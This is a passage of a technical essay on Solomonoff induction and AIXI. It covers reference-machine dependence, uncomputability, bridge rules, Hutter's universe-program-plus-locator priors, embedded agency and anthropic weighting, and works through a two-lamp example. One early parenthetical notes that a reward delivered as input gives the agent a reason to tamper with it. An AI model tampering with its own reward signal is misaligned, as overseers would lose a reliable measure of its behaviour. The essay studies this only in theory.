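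Suppose R has dropped out, one turn remains, and the reward equals the sensor reading. Turning the switch on scores 1 × (16 + 4 + 1)/4,096, and leaving it off scores 0, so AIXI turns it on. The rule adds up the weights of N, S and O before it multiplies by the reward. Lamp B has no effect on the choice, since the reward is part of the percept and all three programs print the same percepts. (A reward that arrives as an input also gives the agent a reason to tamper with that input.)

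### What no one can compute

The obvious way to calculate M(x) is to run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight once it has printed x. The running total approaches M(x) from below, but nobody can tell how far off it is, because a program that has printed nothing for a million steps may still print x. Predictions are harder to estimate because each is a ratio of two such totals, so the estimate can rise or fall as either total improves. The estimate eventually converges, but nobody can be sure at any stage that the next estimate will be more accurate than the current one.

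No cleverer construction could remove this defect. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a simple form of an argument that Hilary Putnam first aimed at Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor, we can build a stream by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The stream is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never learns it. So a predictor that converges on every computable stream cannot be computable. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

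Many people who accept this still treat the Solomonoff prior as a "gold standard" for real systems to approach. Sterkenburg doubts that this gives much guidance. For any computable predictor, someone can pick a universal machine and a limit on computing time that make it count as an approximation. Every approximation also loses the one property that made the ideal attractive, its convergence on all computable sources. He thinks this leaves only the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. This seems right about the theorem, though a designer may still find the ideal useful for thinking about what a given predictor leaves out.

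### The choice of reference machine

Description lengths depend on the machine that runs the programs. Any universal machine can imitate any other with the help of a fixed translating program, so two machines never disagree about a length by more than a constant. The constant can be as large as one likes, though, and a machine built for the purpose can give a short code to any chosen program. Even in the long run, as Sterkenburg points out, there are streams on which the predictions of two Solomonoff priors do not converge with each other. On a stream from a computable source they almost surely do, since both converge to the source. (For an agent that chooses its own data, a badly chosen machine can do lasting harm.)

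The reasoner has no long run to rely on for lamp B. A second machine might have basic instructions that set lamps in matching pairs, so that S takes 8 bits and N takes 10 because it has to remove one of the pair. The ratio of N to S to O is then 4:16:1. The three programs still have a combined weight of 21/4,096, and every prediction about the readings stays the same. But the reasoner now considers it four times as probable that a lamp behind the wall is lit when the switch is on as that there is no second lamp.

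*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026), the most developed recent defence of the theory, accepts the dependence on the machine and tries to justify it. The paper begins with the problem that a reasoner without any bias cannot learn. Suppose a function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and the reasoner has seen it map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Of the functions that fit these observations, exactly as many map 0 to 9 as map 0 to 0. Past experience with other functions doesn't help, because learning what functions tend to be like raises the same problem.

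They propose favouring programs that are short given everything the reasoner already has access to, which they call its information vantage point. For example, someone with a copy of *Hamlet* can specify its text by naming the play, while someone without one has to spell it out. They prove that another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction from this vantage point only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data.

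This is a good reason not to want a machine that is neutral in some absolute sense. Much of Sterkenburg's point still holds, though, since a designer still has to ask what information a given machine builds in and whether that information suits the task. And the result of Ebtekar and colleagues concerns how well a predictor does on the data. Reasoners with ratios of 16:4:1 and 4:16:1 predict every reading equally well, so the result gives no reason to prefer either ratio as an opinion about lamp B.

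Sterkenburg argues that the theory gives Occam's razor less support than people suppose, which weakens any appeal to the razor in defence of the 16:4:1 ratio. The predictions converge because of dominance, which requires only that every source has some positive weight. Replacing the fair coin with a biased one gives the same set of priors, even though a program's weight then no longer depends on its length alone. The preference for short programs is thus one way to describe these priors, and the theorem does not need it. The relative weights of N, S and O, however, depend entirely on that preference.

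### The same prior without programs

M looks like a prior over programs, and programs have insides: variables, loops, perhaps a simulated lamp. But Wood and colleagues show that the same numbers result from a sum that mentions no programs at all. Every program for U that prints anything consists of a code for some machine i followed by that machine's own input. One can therefore add up the inputs for each machine first:

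M(x) = Σ wᵢ × νᵢ(x), summed over all machines i

Here wᵢ is 2 to the power of minus the length of machine i's code, and νᵢ(x) is the chance that machine i prints something beginning with x when its input comes from coin flips. Each νᵢ is a semimeasure, a table that lists only strings and their probabilities. The mixture includes every semimeasure that a computer can approximate from below. Conversely, any mixture of all these semimeasures is the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, provided the weights are positive and a computer can approximate them from below. Earlier work had shown that the two constructions agree up to a constant factor, and Wood and colleagues proved that they define exactly the same set of priors.

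In the second form, a reasoner can merge N, S and O into a single table with a weight of 21/4,096 without losing anything it needs for prediction. It cannot then recover the separate weights, because ratios of 16:4:1 and 4:16:1 can both give that total. The function M therefore assigns no probabilities to claims about lamp B, and a reasoner can do so only if it also keeps the list of programs.

The merging also hides whether the environment involves chance. Sunehag and Hutter observe that a reasoner that is sure the environment is a deterministic program, but unsure which one, acts exactly like a reasoner that allows for environments with real chance in them. M is the same whether the coin flips behind R are on a tape from the start or happen one at a time. Troiani and Murfet add that for any computable Bayesian model, there is a machine whose semimeasure matches, up to a constant factor,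 the probability the model gives the data after averaging over its parameters. The averaging removes the parameters themselves, such as the failure rate of a bulb.

In presenting the theory, Hutter describes prediction as going directly to the next symbol, without first identifying a true, causal or even useful model. Sunehag and Hutter say that a reasoner is looking for an explanation if its loss depends on exactly which program it names. If the loss depends only on the prediction, the program is "only a representation of that prediction and not really a ..." Solomonoff induction is mainly concerned with prediction, and on that task it is fully phenomenalist.

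### Output as observation

Even if a designer keeps the list of programs and reads them as worlds, the theory still includes one bridge rule, that the observation is whatever the program prints. *The Problem with AIXI* calls this rule "completely rigid" and "non-updatable". Rob Bensinger objects there that AIXI assigns no probabilities to different ways its own computations might correspond to things in the world it posits.

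The rule still lets a program do some of the bridging before it prints. A program that simulates the whole room (lamps, wall, sensor, wiring) needs an instruction to print the state of one particular component. Two programs can simulate the same room but print the states of different components. For example, one might print the state of the sensor that points at lamp A, and the other the state of a faulty sensor beside it. These programs print different streams, so the reasoner can use its data to choose between them and learn where in a simulated world its readings come from.

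AIXI cannot treat its own choices in the same way. Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI, explains in *responses to all criticisms of aixi* that Hutter supplied the actions to the environment program as a free extra input. Even a program that simulates the agent's computer in full detail receives the actions from outside the simulation. As long as the actions AIXI sees its body perform match its record of what it chose, the outside input explains them perfectly, and a physical explanation would only make the program longer. Wyeth accepts that this makes AIXI a Cartesian dualist. He expects a small modification to fix the problem, and points to designs that predict actions and percepts together as one sequence.

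The programs in AIXI's hypothesis space also cannot contain an exact copy of AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable. One of three AIXI specialists who answered Bensinger anonymously said this matters little, since people will never fully understand themselves either and an increasingly good approximation is enough for most purposes.

### Qualia factories and simulated universes

Bensinger calls the world as a Solomonoff reasoner sees it a "qualia factory", a mechanism whose function is to produce experiences. In his account, such a reasoner looks for the simplest program that could act on its sensory channel. He thinks it should instead look for the simplest lawful universe in which data like its own would arise in the ordinary course of events.

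Defenders reply that the simplest program for the channel may well be such a universe. *Solomonoff's solipsism*, an online post, claims that the theory gives all its probability to one-dimensional sequences and none to a wider world. A commenter answers that only the predictions are sequences, and that the model producing them can include general laws, 13.7 billion years of history and an observer with a particular sensory apparatus. Such a model needs many bits, but its probability is not zero, and the commenter suspects that laws plus a fixed-size "you are here" would be close to the shortest program. The original poster was not persuaded, and called the larger reality an "extra add-on" never mentioned in the original theory.

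The AIXI specialists made similar points about the agent's own body. One compared AIXI to a child who starts with a self-centred view and learns that a model of a shared world works better. Another considered a case in which someone tampers with the hardware so that, after turn 718, one action has the effect of another. AIXI's hypothesis space already includes this environment because it is computable.

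The defenders are right that a program can contain a simulated universe, and for a stream as rich as a camera's, such a program could easily be shorter than any summary of the pictures. But the data change a program's weight only through what it prints. They can favour a universe with lamp A over a rule of thumb about readings, because the two will eventually print different things, but they can never provide evidence about lamp B, which makes no difference to the output. Bensinger also worries about events that the agent has never experienced, such as damage to its own circuits. He argues that for every program that treats the agent as a physical thing, there will be simpler ones that fit the same past and predict something unphysical afterwards. He offers no proof, and whether he is right depends on how much the past data already reveal about circuits.

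One test case is whether AIXI can expect its observations to end. Bensinger holds that it could never strongly expect this, since a program with a special rule for stopping is longer than one that carries on. Wyeth and one of the specialists answer that the sum already includes programs that stop producing output, and that one can read their weight as a belief in death. A proof by Wood and colleagues partly supports them. It shows that the probability that output stops after any string is never zero, because it is at least a constant times 2^(−K), where K is now the description length of the string's length. However, this minimum depends on how many symbols have arrived and not on what they show, so it is no higher for an agent at a cliff edge. The specialist thought that suitable experience could push the probability close to 1, and said that the question deserved a formal proof or disproof.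 Sterkenburg is wary of the whole interpretation. He asks why, if a binary stream can encode anything, the end of the world would not be encoded in it too.

Other critics reject the assumption, shared by Bensinger and the defenders, that a program describes a world. An instruction to add two numbers doesn't specify whether they are masses or currents. Similarly, the formulas F = ma and P = IV have the same shape, and students have to learn separately what the letters stand for. A programmer may call a variable MASS, but the name disappears when the program is translated into machine code, whose length the prior measures.

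If a 1 in program O's variable B means that lamp B is on, O describes a room where lamp B is lit when lamp A is dark. If a 1 means that lamp B is off, the same 12 bits describe a room where the two lamps always match, which is the room that S was supposed to describe. Solomonoff's theory does not determine which reading is correct, because no prediction depends on it. The 4 to 1 odds between S and O are odds about lamp B only once someone has specified what the variables stand for, and the description length does not include the bits needed to specify that.

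## Building a prior over worlds that contain the observer

In Solomonoff's theory, a program can produce observations by any means, and only its length and output affect its weight. A designer who wants probabilities for physical objects, such as lamps and walls, can instead build each hypothesis from two programs. One generates a universe, and the other finds the observer in that universe and outputs the observer's observations. Hutter, who had introduced AIXI ten years earlier, used this construction in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2010) to compare theories in physics.

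### A universe program and a locator

Hutter makes five assumptions:

1. An observer's experience is a single sequence of bits that grows over time.
2. An objective world exists, independent of any particular observer in it.
3. The world is computable, so some finite program would output its entire history.
4. The observer is a computable process inside that world.
5. The programs for the universe and the observer are random draws from all programs.

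The first assumption gives the observer only what a phenomenalist would. The second and fourth make the construction physicalist because they posit a world that produces the bits and place the observer inside it.

To avoid arguments about human perception, Hutter uses a video camera as the observer. A universe program q runs on a universal machine U and outputs a string u, which encodes the whole history of the universe like an extremely detailed film. A second program s, the locator, takes u as an extra input and outputs the camera's recording o:

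U(q) = u

U(s, u) = o

The universe program q is the objective part, since it is the same for every observer in that universe. The locator s, the subjective part, specifies where the camera is, which way it points and what it can register. Two cameras in one room share q but differ in s. Physicists usually mean q alone by a theory of everything, while Hutter calls the pair a *complete* theory of everything. Among the pairs that reproduce all the observations so far, he selects the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s).

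Program S from the two-lamp example has roughly this structure. The part that sets the lamps is a small q, and the instruction to print lamp A is a small s.

Hutter estimates how many bits it takes to locate one person in the universe. If we sort all the stars that have ever existed by date of creation, the Sun's place in the list takes about 75 bits to write down. Picking out Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person among 7 billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a program simulating known physics would take about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest such program might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits, which is still far more than the 111 bits for the location. But the 111 bits don't include the code that recognises a star or a person in the simulation's raw output and extracts the signals in that person's nerves, and this code could be much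 longer.

The same accounting explains why astronomers were right to move the Earth from the centre. A geocentric model has a simple locator because it describes the sky as we see it. A heliocentric model needs extra code in s to convert its coordinates into views from Earth, so it is preferred only if it shortens q by more than it lengthens s. If a theory gets some observations wrong, Hutter adds the length of a table of corrections. If it gives only probabilities, he adds −log₂ P(o), the number of bits needed to encode the observations using those probabilities.

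### Why a theory that contains everything predicts nothing

Without the locator, the shortest theories would be useless. A very short program can print the counting numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). The resulting string contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. But a machine that has read 101 will find those digits in 1010, where a 0 comes next, and in 1011, where a 1 comes next. In the long run both continuations are equally common, so the theory gives the machine no reason to expect one over the other.

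The machine could make predictions if it knew its place in the string. But our universe's record appears at the position given by reading the record as a binary number, so stating that position takes as many bits as the record itself. The locator has to contain all the information that the short program left out.

A program that runs every computable universe has a milder form of the same defect. It contains our universe, if ours is computable, along with others that match ours until tomorrow and then diverge. To predict anything, its locator has to say which universe the observer is in, which amounts to supplying q. The following lengths are invented to show how the comparison works:

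| Theory | Universe program | Locator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One universe | 400 bits | 300 bits | 700 bits |
| All computable universes | 50 bits | 900 bits | 950 bits |

The second theory's universe program is 350 bits shorter than the first's, but its total is 250 bits longer once the locators are included. Its 900 bits could consist of 400 to name the universe, 300 to find the observer there, and 200 to separate that universe's bits from all the others. On that breakdown, the gap would still be 250 bits if our physics took 4,000 bits instead of 400, because both totals would rise by the same amount. Hutter makes the general point that the all-universes version of any theory physicists arrive at is longer only by a constant.

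Both pairs in the table print the same observations, so the preference for one universe rests entirely on code length, as did the preference for S over O.

### From the shortest pair to a prior

Hutter's rule picks one pair, but a Bayesian reasoner needs to keep them all. The obvious way to do this is to weight each pair by 2 to the power of minus its total length, as *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2017) does. With the invented lengths, the one-universe pair is 2^250 times as probable as the other. The probability that lamp B is on is the total weight of the surviving pairs whose universe contains a lit lamp B, divided by the total weight of all surviving pairs.

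This requires a convention for what the bits of u mean. In one of Hutter's examples, each bit records whether a particle occupies a given point of space and time. A convention like that rules out reading program O as a room where the lamps match, but the designer has to supply it.

Leuenberger also redefines the data as the state of the whole brain, which the locator must extract. His reason is that damage to the visual cortex changes a person's experience even when the signals from their eyes stay the same. He puts the memory capacity of a human brain at a petabyte or more, and expects a randomly assembled human-like brain state to need a description of about that size. The state of a person who really lived has a far shorter description, consisting of the laws of physics and a locator. This is a good argument that the two-part description is shorter than a copy of the data, but it doesn't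 rule out an even shorter program of some other kind.

Hutter's fifth assumption gives a reason to favour short programs. Adding useless bits to the end of a program does not change what it does, so a short program has many more padded versions than a long one. Among programs of up to 1,000 bits, a 700-bit program has about 2^300 versions and a 950-bit program has about 2^50. A random draw is therefore about 2^250 times as likely to land on a version of the shorter program. Hutter uses this count to prove that we are most probably in the simplest universe consistent with our observations. His proof covers only an observer who sees the entire universe, though the same counting works for pairs. The proof also assumes that every computable universe exists, which is the theory his own rule ranks slightly lower.

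### Cai's bridge rule

A locator is a bridge rule written as a program. Cai, the tile-sized agent from *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, shows how evidence can bear on such a rule. Its neighbours can be white, black or grey, and it has received these colours from them:

| Moment | South | West | North | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyan | yellow | yellow | magenta |
| 2 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |
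| 3 | cyan | yellow | cyan | magenta |
| 4 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |

Suppose Cai is sure of the physical law that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades and nothing else changes. Cai can combine this law with either of two bridge rules.

- **Plain rule:** black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta, in every direction.
- **Rule with an exception:** the same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan.

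Under the plain rule, the northern tile was white at moment 2, black at moment 3 and white again at moment 4. The law never turns a white tile black, so the probability that the law and the plain rule both hold falls to zero. Under the rule with the exception, the tile was grey at moment 3, which it could have become by swapping with a neighbour. So the colours can be evidence against a bridge rule even when the physics is not in question.

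Cai could also keep the plain rule and adopt Bensinger's more complicated law, under which some white tiles turn black. Hutter's sum gives a way to compare the two hypotheses. Suppose, again with invented lengths, that the complicated law takes 60 bits and the plain rule 10, while the simple law takes 30 and the rule with the exception 25. The totals are then 70 bits and 55 bits, so the prior odds favour the simple law with the exception by about 33,000 to 1. Later colours could still overturn those odds.

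Bensinger warns against putting all of a hypothesis's complexity into either its physical model or its bridge rules. If bridge rules can be arbitrarily complex, an agent could conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each atom to some complex experience. Hutter's sum penalises this hypothesis and the string of counting numbers because in both cases the locator has to contain all the information about what is observed.

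At the opposite extreme, the physical world has the same structure as the agent's experiences and the bridge rule is trivial. Hutter's rule also permits this, because the "universe" u can be the observation stream itself, with a locator that copies it out. This is a phenomenalist hypothesis in two parts, and for a stream as simple as the lamp readings, it would probably be the shortest pair available. The two-part form therefore favors a world with rooms in it only if the stream is rich enough that describing a world and a place in it is shorter than describing the stream directly.

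Bensinger argues in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014) that a physicalist agent would probably still need bridge rules even after it understood its own hardware. Data and hypotheses serve different functions, and an agent that had both but no link between them would record colours without ever updating its beliefs about tiles. The one possible exception he mentions is updateless decision theory, which has no hypotheses to update.

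Cai's picture of itself is also too simple. A single tile can't carry out Cai's reasoning, so either the reasoning happens outside the grid or the tiles have a finer structure that Cai has not discovered.

### A universe that computes the agent

Hutter's camera records but does not reason, which leaves a similar gap. No computable universe could contain a machine that always found the shortest pair, because finding it is uncomputable. Soares asks for a version of the induction problem in which the universe contains the agent and runs its computations.

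He begins by writing Solomonoff's problem as a formula. An environment M is any Turing machine that prints bits in order. On turn t, the agent A has seen the earlier bits and states a probability Aₜ that the next bit, Mₜ, is 1. Its score in that environment is

S_M(A) = Σ over t of [Mₜ log Aₜ + (1 − Mₜ) log(1 − Aₜ)]

Only one of the two terms counts on each turn, depending on whether the bit was 1 or 0, so the score is minus the agent's total log loss. The overall score averages over environments, where ⟨M⟩ is the number of bits needed to specify M:

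SI(A) = Σ over M of 2^(−⟨M⟩) × S_M(A)

Soares gives no such formula for the embedded problem. If it had the same form, it would be

N(A) = Σ over W in E(A) of w(W) × score(A, W)

and each of its three ingredients is an open question. E(A) is the set of universes that could contain the algorithm A. In Solomonoff's problem every agent faces the same environments, but almost all Turing machines do not contain a given algorithm, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it is for one to do so. The set also has to include the real universe, whose physics may differ from present theories as much as those differ from Newton's.

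The score is unclear because an embedded agent can do more than predict. It might build a new sensor or make its surroundings more predictable, and Soares asks whether either should count as learning well. The weight w(W) should favour simple universes, but that requires a measure of simplicity for whatever kind of thing a possible universe turns out to be.

A Solomonoff reasoner is also larger than any environment it considers, because its calculations include all of them, whereas an embedded agent is smaller than its universe. Limiting the calculations doesn't solve this problem. If a machine tries 1,000 programs and runs each for up to a million steps per turn, it can take a billion steps per turn, and any universe that computes it must be able to do the same. The machine only considers universes that take at most a million steps per turn, so it assigns probability zero to its own existence.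 Soares concludes that an embedded agent has to reason about universes it cannot compute.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a simple change to AIXI, in which the agent uses a Solomonoff prior to predict its actions and percepts as one sequence. If an adversary chooses the settings of a switch, the agent can fail to learn even that a reading always matches the switch. Rescaling the prior fixes this for deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever cause the failure.

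*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) requires the hypothesis space to contain, for each environment under consideration, the universe in which the agent interacts with that environment. Wyeth and Hutter's agent does not meet this requirement, because its choices are harder to compute than any universe in its hypothesis space. The paper meets it by using an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what machines will output, including machines that consult the oracle. The hypothesis space then contains universes that include arbitrarily good approximations of the ideal agent. The paper excludes cases in which the environment rewrites the agent.

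However, a "universe" in their theory is a probability distribution over sequences of actions and percepts. It includes the agent but not lamp B, because the sequences contain only what the agent does and observes. An agent can therefore model itself as part of a universe without representing what is behind the wall.

### Worlds that contain some observer

A designer can require only that a world contain observers of some kind, which is a weaker requirement than Soares's. The designer then weights whole worlds by simplicity and discards those without observers. Bensinger lists a related question, how to condition on the reasoner's own existence, as a subproblem of naturalized induction.

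Suppose an empty world has a 5-bit program, a world of crystals has an 8-bit program, and two worlds with observers have programs of 12 and 14 bits. At first the empty world has a probability of 0.88, and the two inhabited worlds have less than 0.01 between them. Once the designer removes the worlds without observers, the inhabited ones have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. This explains why a reasoner that favours simplicity should not expect an empty world. But any observation implies an observer, so the reasoner would reach the same probabilities after its first observation even if the designer had not removed any worlds.

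The larger change is that this prior no longer counts the length of a locator, which brings back the problem Hutter was trying to solve. The program that runs all computable universes contains observers with every possible record, so no evidence can rule it out. It predicts nothing, yet at 50 bits it has a higher prior probability than the 400-bit program for our universe. The designer therefore needs a rule for dividing a world's probability among the observers in it.

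One option is to give equal shares to all observers with the same evidence, but equal shares are undefined when there are infinitely many such observers. Another is to give larger shares to observers who are easier to specify. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* takes this approach. It treats conscious beings as patterns of information and weights each pattern by the chance that a random program prints it. When the shortest program for a pattern consists of a universe and a locator, this weighting amounts to Hutter's sum.

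To assign equal shares, the designer must also define what counts as an observer. Hutter avoids this by letting the random draw land on any location in any universe, whether or not anything lives there, and then using the recorded observations to narrow down the possibilities.

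## What makes a prior over physical worlds hard to define

Hutter's pairs of a universe program and a locator give a prior over worlds only after the designer has made some awkward decisions: how to write down physical states, how to measure simplicity, how to divide a world's probability among the places in it that match the data, and how to treat the agent's own actions.

### A common format for physical theories

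Bayes' rule compares hypotheses by the probability each gives to the same event. Programs that print observation streams share an alphabet, so "the next symbol is 1" means the same thing for all of them. Physical theories have no common alphabet for describing states. In Cai's grid, a state is a shade for every tile. In Newtonian mechanics, it is a position and a velocity for every particle. In quantum mechanics, it is a wave function, which assigns a complex number to every possible arrangement of the particles.

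Suppose a reasoner gives these three theories probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and wants the probability that lamp B is on. It has to add up the share of each theory's probability that goes to states where lamp B is lit. But "lamp B is on" is a claim about tiles in one theory, moving particles in another and a wave function in the third. A designer can write those three translations by hand, but the reasoner will have no translation for a fourth theory it thinks of later. Time causes a similar problem, because a physical universe may contain nothing that corresponds to the turns and observations in Solomonoff's problem, as Soares observes.

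The usual solution is to encode every world as a string of bits, as Hutter does. This works only if every possible world is computable. Özkural (2015) argues from physics in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* that every possible world is. A finite number of parameters describes a finite quantum system. A universal quantum computer can simulate any local quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate the quantum computer. The Bekenstein bound limits the entropy of any region with a given size and energy, which rules out finite systems that hold infinite information.

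These are good arguments about present physics, and Soares agrees that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, seems computable to any finite precision. But they limit what a machine can ever believe based on today's physics, and the machine may need to correct that physics. Encoding also doesn't solve the translation problem, because the pattern of bits that means "lamp B is on" still differs from one theory to the next. Kosoy and Appel look for common ground between theories in facts about which programs a world runs and what they output.

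### When the reference machine ruins an agent

In passive prediction of a computable stream, a bad choice of reference machine adds only a bounded amount of error. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that there is no such guarantee for an agent that acts.

In one construction, Leike and Hutter consider an agent that lives for exactly m turns and has two possible actions. They build a universal machine on which every program must begin with m extra bits, one for each turn. If a turn's bit is 1, the machine reverses the agent's action on that turn before passing it to the rest of the program. In the lamp example, half of program N's weight now goes to versions in which turning the switch on lights the lamp on turn 1, and half to versions in which it leaves the lamp dark. The first reading shows which versions are right about turn 1, but the bit for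 turn 2 is independent of the bit for turn 1, so the agent has learned nothing about what the switch will do next. All actions look equally good to this agent for its whole life. Leike and Hutter accept that the machine is unnatural, since all its programs are longer than m bits.

The other construction, the dogmatic prior, is harder to dismiss. It starts from any rule that a computer can follow, such as "always leave the switch off". An environment called "hell" gives the same percepts as the ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows the rule, and gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. For any small positive number ε, some universal machine assigns hell a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2.

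Let ε be 0.05, and suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.1 per turn with the switch off but could earn 1 per turn with it on. Hell and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions while the switch is off, so the odds stay at 20 to 1 against the ordinary mixture. The agent therefore expects at most 1/21, or about 0.048, per turn from turning the switch on. That is less than 0.1, so it leaves the switch off forever, even though its predictions about what it sees are excellent throughout.

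As with lamp B, nothing the agent observes is evidence for or against hell, but here the agent could run a test by using the switch once, and its prior stops it from doing so. With a suitable machine, Leike and Hutter can even make the policy of doing nothing score very close to the maximum on a well-known measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the machine.

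One possible repair is to allow only machines that can imitate a good machine, and be imitated by it, using short translating programs. This test might still allow the bad machine in the example above, which needs only 5 extra bits to run the good machine's programs. A translating program in the other direction has to include the rule, the value of ε and a fixed overhead, but it is also short for a rule as simple as "always off". The test also assumes that someone has already picked a good machine to compare with. Markus Müller, the physicist who defends algorithmic idealism, tried to avoid this assumption by looking for a stable set of weights on machines based on how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists.

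Another repair keeps the prior unchanged and makes the agent explore. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible on any reference machine. To achieve this, it must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter also doubt that this standard of performance is a good one, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap where no action makes any difference.

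### Letting physics choose the machine

Özkural proposes to remove the arbitrary choice by using the universe itself as the reference machine. Instead of counting the bits in a program, he measures the volume of the smallest physical device that could emit a message x:

C(x) = min V(M), over all physical machines M that emit x

V(M) is the machine's volume. To turn this into a prior, he gives each machine a weight of e^(−λV(M)), adds up the weights of the machines whose message begins with x, and divides by the total for all machines that emit anything. This deals with one standard complaint about description length, that shuffling the numbering of programs can make any chosen one short. A machine with a shuffled numbering has to store the shuffle, which adds to its volume.

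The proposal still leaves choices to the designer. If two machines have volumes of 10 and 12 units, the prior favours the smaller by 7.4 to 1 when λ is 1, but by only 1.2 to 1 when λ is 0.1. Özkural calls 1 the unbiased value but suggests that a smaller value may be preferable for physical reasons. He also lists six alternative measures based on energy or on action (energy multiplied by time), and he gives no proof that they rank machines in the same order.

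Solomonoff found an objective machine of his own but rejected it because it contained no prior information, which he thought a useful predictor must have. Özkural replies that a designer can supply this information separately, in a memory bank. He admits that the universe is the lowest-level computer and that science has no complete description of how it computes.

A more serious problem for a physicalist prior is that volume cannot compare our laws of physics with different ones, because it measures the size of devices under our laws. A reasoner that is unsure about physics needs that comparison. The weights also apply to machines that could emit the data, and the smallest such machine need not contain lamp B.

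### Machine dependence or computability

Some critics worry that Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of machine, and its defenders reply that the priors for different machines all converge as data accumulate. To the worry that the prior is not computable, they reply that real systems can use approximations. These replies conflict, because two computable approximations need not converge with each other.

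Putnam's argument shows that for any computable prior p, there is a computable stream D that p never learns to predict. Another computable approximation, p′, can give D positive probability at the start. If the data turn out to be D, p′ eventually assigns probability near 1 to each next symbol, while p's predictions stay no better than guessing. The two approximations might come from different reference machines or from different ways of approximating the same one. A designer could require all approximations to rule out the same streams, but that would build in a stronger assumption about the world than computability.

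So a defender can either keep guaranteed convergence with a prior that no machine can use, or adopt a usable prior whose arbitrary features may persist however much evidence the agent sees. The defender could treat the uncomputable prior as what the agent really believes and the approximation as a tool for reporting it, but it is hard to see what would make this true of a physical machine when everything it does follows from a computable prior.

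The dilemma applies to any prior meant to cover all computable hypotheses. A physicalist loses less by giving up convergence, because convergence never determined the state of lamp B.

### Many places that fit the same data

Suppose a world has a corridor of infinitely many rooms, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each room holds a copy of the agent, and all the copies have had identical observations so far. The next reading will be 1 in odd-numbered rooms and 0 in even-numbered rooms. The agent knows all this. What probability should it assign to its next reading being 1?

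An agent cannot assign equal probability to infinitely many numbered rooms. It also cannot rely on counting them, because the result depends on the order. In numerical order, the fraction of odd rooms approaches 1/2. If the agent instead counts two odd rooms for each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), it still eventually reaches every room, but the fraction approaches 2/3.

The best general repair is Hutter's locator, which gives each place a weight that shrinks with the length of its description. The weights now have a finite total, but the answer depends on how the designer assigns them:

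| Weight given to room n | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|
| 1/2ⁿ | 0.67 |
| 1/(n(n + 1)) | 0.69 |
| 1/2ⁿ, after swapping the numbers 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on | 0.33 |

The corridor is the same in every row, so the weighting can affect what the agent expects to see as well as its beliefs about things it will never see. The damage to its predictions is limited because a universe program and a locator together produce one stream, and the convergence theorem applies to the pair. If the agent's room number takes 60 bits to write, not knowing where it is adds at most about 60 bits of log loss.

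When the number of copies is finite, a different question is whether a world should be more probable because it contains more of them. Two worlds might have programs of equal length, but the first contains one observer who matches the data and the second contains 1,024. If each copy counts as much as the single observer, the second world starts out 1,024 times as probable as the first. With locators, each copy needs about 10 extra bits to single it out, so it gets about 1/1,024 of the single observer's weight, and the two worlds are about equally probable. This result is sensible, but it requires all the copies to be equally hard to locate. A copy beside a landmark has a shorter locator and therefore gets more weight than the others.

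Some matching observers may be Boltzmann brains, which form by a chance arrangement of matter, complete with false memories. In a world that lasts long enough, they could greatly outnumber ordinary observers with the same memories, and a reasoner that gave all of them equal shares would expect its next observation to be noise. Locators help if describing an ordinary person's place in history takes fewer bits than giving the time and position of a Boltzmann brain. Özkural argues that in a finite observable universe, any Boltzmann brain is improbable, and one with much more entropy than the universe is impossible. This argument requires the reasoner to already know that its universe is finite.

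### Actions that the world predicts

AIXI's environment programs take the agent's actions as external input. But if the world contains the agent, the world's laws produce those actions, so a complete hypothesis also predicts them.

Soares uses the Heating Up game to show what a free input leaves out. An agent faces a box of prizes. Action P takes one prize, and action X cracks the box open and takes ten. X requires a very long calculation, which heats the agent's hardware. The box destroys all the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat. An AIXI environment program receives only the symbol X, not the calculation that led to it, so it cannot connect the agent's thinking with the temperature.

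But once hypotheses predict actions, an action becomes evidence. Suppose the machine with the lamp gives two hypotheses equal probability. Under one, it turns the switch on 90 percent of the time and the bulb works. Under the other, it turns the switch on 10 percent of the time and the bulb is dead. Before it acts, the chance that the bulb works is 1/2. Given that it turns the switch on, the chance is 0.9. An onlooker would be right to reason like this. But a machine that does so may choose "on" partly because that choice is evidence that the bulb works, as an agent following evidential decision theory would.

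The version of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter modified to predict its own actions, which they call joint AIXI, works this way. When it considers an action a after a history h, the weight of hypothesis i becomes

wᵢ × νᵢ(h, a) / ξ(h, a)

where wᵢ is the prior weight, νᵢ is the hypothesis's probability for the sequence and ξ is the average over all hypotheses. In ordinary AIXI, only percepts change the weights.

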